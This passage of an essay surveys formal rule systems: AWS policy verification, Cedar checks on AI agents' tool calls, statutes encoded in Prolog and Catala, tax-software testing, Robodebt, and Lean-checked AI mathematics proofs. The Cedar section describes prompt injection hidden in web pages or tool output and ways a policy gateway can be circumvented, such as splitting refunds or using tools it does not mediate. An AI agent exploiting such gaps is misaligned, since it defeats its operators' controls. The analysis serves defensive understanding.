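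Backes and colleagues wrote that AWS ran Zelkova many millions of times a day and that it answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. More recently, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported about one billion calls a day to one solver across several Amazon products. These company figures measure usage and speed. They don't measure how many faulty policies the tools caught, or how many a person approved anyway.

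Outsiders have limited means of checking because Zelkova's code is not public, as *CloudSec* (2023) notes. That paper presents an open-source alternative, whose developers ran into sudden slowdowns with two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Some AWS customers have built their own tools. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe one that Stedi uses to help show that its staff cannot reach its customers' data. This is again the company's own account.

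### Who states what the policy should do

Zelkova originally needed a person to specify which access was acceptable. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, which describes a later AWS service called IAM Access Analyzer, says that few customers have the skills for this. The service therefore works out who has access first, and the customer then says whether that access is intended.

To make these statements readable, Amazon's engineers gave up some exactness. Suppose a policy allows requests from network A, network B or organization 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The service would summarize this in three findings:

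- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organization 2 have access.
- Requests from network B have access if they come from organization 1.

The finding about organization 2 is not quite true, because the policy denies its requests if they come through network B. The company had an exact answer, but its engineers decided that exceptions such as "except through network B" would make the findings harder to judge, so it showed customers an approximate one. The error is on the safe side, since it overstates who has access.

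An AWS feature called Block Public Access stops customers from accidentally exposing their data to the public. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the feature has to count the internet addresses that a policy lets in. A solver can count them, but a person had to define "public" by deciding how many addresses are enough.

If the solver runs out of time, the feature treats the data as public and blocks access, which is cautious but can shut out legitimate users. When Amazon's engineers tested a newer solver, it failed to finish some problems that the old one had solved. Replacing the old solver could therefore have locked out customers who had changed nothing, so the engineers kept both.

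### Permissions for AI agents

AWS now uses Cedar to restrict AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a tool's output. It concludes that security engineers should treat the model as untrusted. According to the AgentCore documentation, a gateway intercepts each tool request from an agent and checks it against Cedar policies before allowing it.

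This arrangement has a clear advantage over instructions in a prompt, because the gateway enforces the policy even if an attacker manipulates the model. But it enforces the policy as written, which may not be what the author intended. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of less than $500. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the agent could pay out $2,000 in five refunds of $400 unless the application also supplies a running total for the policy to check. The gateway also can't stop an agent from using a tool that the agent can reach without going through it.

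Agents can write such policies as well as obey them. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes Cedar policies with guidance from a verifier. If the agent mistranslated what the customer wanted, somebody would get the wrong permissions.

### Statutes as programs

Laws resemble formal rules more than most texts do, and researchers have long tried to turn them into programs. The best-known early attempt is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues. As Parliament passed it in 1981, the Act makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Leaving out dates, the two provisions look roughly like this in Prolog:

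```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), parent(P, X), citizen_or_settled(P).
citizen(X) :- found_abandoned(X), \+ contrary_shown(X).
```

Prolog's sign \+, which means "it cannot be shown that", suits the exception better than an ordinary "not" would. If officials later learn that the child's mother was a tourist, they can add this fact and the program will withdraw its conclusion. But the program also treats the contrary as "not shown" when nobody has looked for the parents, or when a letter from the mother hasn't been opened, and a court might disagree. The Act also requires people who apply for naturalization to be "of good character", and a program can only prompt its user for that judgment.

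The program was a research project and did not decide anyone's citizenship. Catala, a more recent language, is intended for official use. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed it around the way statutes state a general rule and then list exceptions. One of their examples is the US tax rule for people who sell their home. They can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from their taxable income, or up to $500,000 if they are a couple who file jointly and meet certain conditions. In simplified form:

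```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition joint_return and couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

On a profit of $400,000, a single person would have $150,000 of taxable gain and a qualifying couple would have none. In most programming languages, a programmer would merge the rule and its exception into a single "if ... else", and a lawyer would then have to work out which part came from which paragraph of the law. Catala keeps the rule and exception separate, and the programmer writes each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing one.

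While translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the government's official implementation. They also proved that the main steps of Catala's compiler preserve a program's meaning. The proof does not cover the translation of the statute into Catala code, so lawyers have to check that step.

Merigoux and colleagues observed that lawyers and programmers who worked on the code together had productive discussions about what the legislature intended. This suggests that lawyers can follow Catala when they work with a programmer, but it doesn't show how often a lawyer working alone would notice a missing exception.

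### Testing tax software without a full specification

For most tax software, nobody has written a complete formal specification, and it is often hard to say what the right tax is for an unusual person. Trivedi, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado who favors formal languages for telling AI systems about goals and constraints, has worked on a way around this. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2023), Tizpaz-Niari, Trivedi and colleagues compare pairs of taxpayers. US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, for example, so a blind person should never do worse than a sighted person whose return is otherwise identical. If x and y are two such returns, x is the blind person's and T is the tax that the software calculates, then

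T(x) ≤ T(y)

A computer can test this on thousands of random pairs without knowing the correct tax for either person. Like individual fairness, the rule depends on deciding which people count as similar, and the researchers consulted tax and legal experts about this. The researchers found several bugs in an open-source tax program, including missing conditions for eligibility. A reader can understand each of these rules by itself, which is an advantage over a full translation of the tax code. But software can pass all the tests and still be wrong, for instance by charging everyone $100 too much.

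### Robodebt: an exact rule that was unlawful

In all these projects, the builders wanted the rules to be right and looked for mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when they do not. It looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits, and its central rule was simple:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The rule spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. By that calculation, she had hidden income while on benefits and owed money. She then had to prove otherwise, in some cases with payslips several years old.

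The law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not establish a debt. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

People could understand this rule without training in logic, and a verifier would have confirmed that the software applied it correctly. Some of the people who read it recognized the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. Neither group had the power to stop the rule, and the government accepted the tribunal's rulings for the people concerned while continuing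 to apply the rule to others.

Officials eventually faced consequences, but by then many of the people affected had lived with false debts for years. The Royal Commission referred some people for possible legal action, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct.

Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, generated findings of unemployment fraud, often without human review. The state agency later re-examined 22,427 of these automatic findings and determined that about 93% were wrong.

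### Accountability and the choice of cases

Formal rules make decisions easier to trace. The Royal Commission could state in one line how Robodebt had calculated debts, but a neural network that had estimated the same debts would have been much harder to investigate.

Accountability for a wrong rule depended on institutions. The people accused under Robodebt got their money back because of courts and public pressure, and the rule's precision served mainly as evidence.

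These cases can't show how often formal rules work well. The people who built MYCIN, Cedar, Zelkova and Catala also wrote most of the reports on them, and they had good reason to publish successes. Robodebt and MiDAS became known because they harmed so many people that courts and official bodies investigated. A benefits program that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year might appear in neither kind of report. Also, nobody ran the same benefits system with equally careful rules in ordinary English for comparison. To estimate how much formal rules improve decisions, researchers would have to choose a group of systems before knowing how they turned out and count the errors in all of them.

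## Computer-checked proofs in mathematics as a record of use

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians accepted several major results from AI systems mainly because a computer had checked the proofs. This is probably the largest record so far of people relying on an AI system's work through a formal language. The language is Lean, which Cedar's developers also used to write their model. People who had no part in producing the proofs did some of the checking.

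### What Lean checks and what a person has to read

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. This one says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The top line defines n as even if there is a k such that n equals 2k. ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement, which runs from "theorem" to ":=", is that if two numbers are even, their sum is even. The last three lines prove this by letting m be half of a and n be half of b, giving m + n as half of the sum, and using a standard procedure called omega to do the arithmetic.

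Lean turns a proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. A reviewer also has to rule out two loopholes, both of which software can search for. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an author can add new axioms.

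Once Lean's kernel has verified the proof, people can skip it, but they still have to read the definition and the statement to validate that they match what was intended. If the definition had left out the 2 and read "∃ k, n = k", every number would count as even, and Lean would still accept a proof of the theorem.

### Who checked the results of autumn 2026

Mathematicians used proof checkers before AI systems could write proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales turned to one after referees spent years on his sphere-packing proof and could not certify it. Peter Scholze wanted a Lean proof to convince himself that his own result was correct. Such projects needed teams of volunteers, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

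AI has greatly reduced the work of formalizing proofs. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) gives forty hours per page as the old rule of thumb for formalizing an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that research papers take 20 times as much effort per page, Cook estimates 132,800 hours for a 166-page paper that OpenAI verified in Lean in 17 hours. The saving is very large even though the factor of 20 is a guess and 17 hours on many computers isn't equivalent to 17 hours of one person's work.

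That paper concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. In November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three more results in order of how well people had "digested" them:

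| Result | Who produced it | Version for human readers | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blow-up in the Euler equations (fluids without viscosity) | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | a readable paper | yes |
| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | a paper with a clear strategy that still needs proper writing | yes |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with an AI model | none | yes |

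The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a known series of zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The generalized version extends this claim to a family of related functions. The Lean proof had about 17 million lines. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than a year and a half just to look at them all.

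Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude. The next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checkers, and says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The article overlooks the possibility that the theorem at the end of the code is not the Riemann hypothesis. That is easy to rule out, because Mathlib, a shared Lean library, already defines the zeta function, and the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, which a number theorist can read in minutes.

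The two Navier–Stokes results show why somebody has to read a theorem's statement, since a headline could describe both in the same words. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth external force to act on the fluid. Alpöge and Buckmaster prove that the fluid can blow up without such a force, which is a stronger theorem.

### How a wrong statement makes a hard problem easy

Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, is also short in Lean:

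```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
    (hn : 2 < n) : x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

If the author types 0 > x instead of 0 < x, the theorem covers no cases, because no natural number is less than 0. It is true for the same reason that "all winged elephants are blue" is true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

A different mistake makes the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem false. In ordinary arithmetic, the theorem's conclusion can be written as xⁿ + yⁿ − zⁿ ≠ 0. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. With x = y = 1, z = 2 and n = 3, the expression is 1 + 1 − 8, which is also 0 in Lean. An AI system could then disprove the formal statement in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof.

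Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five problem collections used to test AI provers, reports statements that applied to nothing because their assumptions contradicted each other. It also reports that Lean's subtraction had changed the meaning of several problems in two of the collections. Another statement left out the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions, without which the theorem does not hold.

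*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviewed miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 problems, and found 16 (3.3%) whose formal versions were impossible to prove. The causes included missing brackets and wrong functions. It also found statements that were much easier than the original problems, so more than 3.3% of the statements were faulty. Unprovable statements are also easier to discover, because every prover fails on them. A statement that is too easy raises a prover's score, so the prover's developers have little reason to look for a fault.

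AI systems can help search for errors in formalised statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes using one to check each theorem, and the definitions it relied on, for subtle errors. But an AI system may misread a statement in the same way as its translator, just as GPT-5 shared the students' misreading of "colleagues".

Sometimes a formal statement should differ from the original. Erdős Problem 123, as posted online, concerns three whole numbers a, b and c that are at least 1 and share no factors. The problem is to determine whether every large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another. If a, b and c are all 1, the only such number is 1, so the literal answer is a trivial "no". Snyder, in *Star Fleet Math*, presents an AI system's Lean proof that the answer is "yes" when all three numbers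 are greater than 1, a version labelled "IntendedStatement" in the code. Most mathematicians would probably agree that this is the intended problem, but they would be relying on their sense of what makes it interesting, which no proof checker can provide.

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without confirming the argument that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean only needs Lean to accept the result, so it may replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is still proved, provided its statement is right, but a mathematician who studies the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

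Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This limit applies to a method that must handle all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from agreeing on what one theorem means.

### Certainty without understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Its central argument is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Gowers, 2026, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*). Famous problems have been useful targets because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve them. The medalists wrote that developing such ideas takes time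 and depends on human interaction (The Straits Times, 2026, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). If an AI system solves a problem in a way that nobody can follow, mathematicians lose a useful target and gain few ideas.

Early reactions to the proofs support this concern. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford who signed the declaration, said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper could help the field after serious rewriting but did not yet teach mathematicians much. Both believed the proof was correct. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University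 as saying that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all".

Others reply that understanding can come later. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret machine-made proofs as they already do with long human ones. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. This is a strong point about using results, because many theorems in number theory begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true", and the Lean proof removed that condition from all of them before anybody understood why the hypothesis is true.

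The proofs have already become easier to study. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that Fields medalists were starting to understand it. The line count is weak evidence, since shortening code can make it harder to read. The Euler proof is a better example, because its authors wrote a readable paper to go with the Lean version.

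Gowers did not sign the medalists' declaration, but he agrees with them that a later explanation does not replace what people learn by attempting a problem themselves. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but he later understood polynomials much better because he had tried. He disagrees with the declaration's ranking of aims because some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and he does not want to call their attitude wrong.

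The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (quoted in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, The New Indian Express). This is close to Michie's criterion, and researchers could test it in the same way, by giving some mathematicians a machine's proof to study, telling others only that the theorem is true, and comparing how both groups do on related problems.

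### What carries over to other rules

Mathematicians can rely on a computer-checked proof they have not read because the statement is much shorter than the proof. A specification of a large program may be nearly as hard to read as the program, so a proof that the program meets it may save much less work.

Mathematical terms also have agreed definitions, unlike "asleep" or "good character", and checking whether a number is prime doesn't require a sensor. A Lean proof that software followed the Robodebt formula would not have made the debts lawful.

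The number of expert readers also affects whether mistakes in a formal statement are found. The Riemann hypothesis is so well known that readers would have caught a wrong formal version within days. The problems in miniF2F attracted far less scrutiny, and mistakes survived even though mathematics has exact definitions and many capable readers. An office's access policy or a household's rule for its robot may have only one reader, who has never seen a correct version to compare it with.

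The method should carry over best to requirements that resemble theorems, such as Cedar's guarantee that only a list's owner, readers and editors can read it. A manager can understand that guarantee without studying the solver's work, and the application's records define who belongs to each group.
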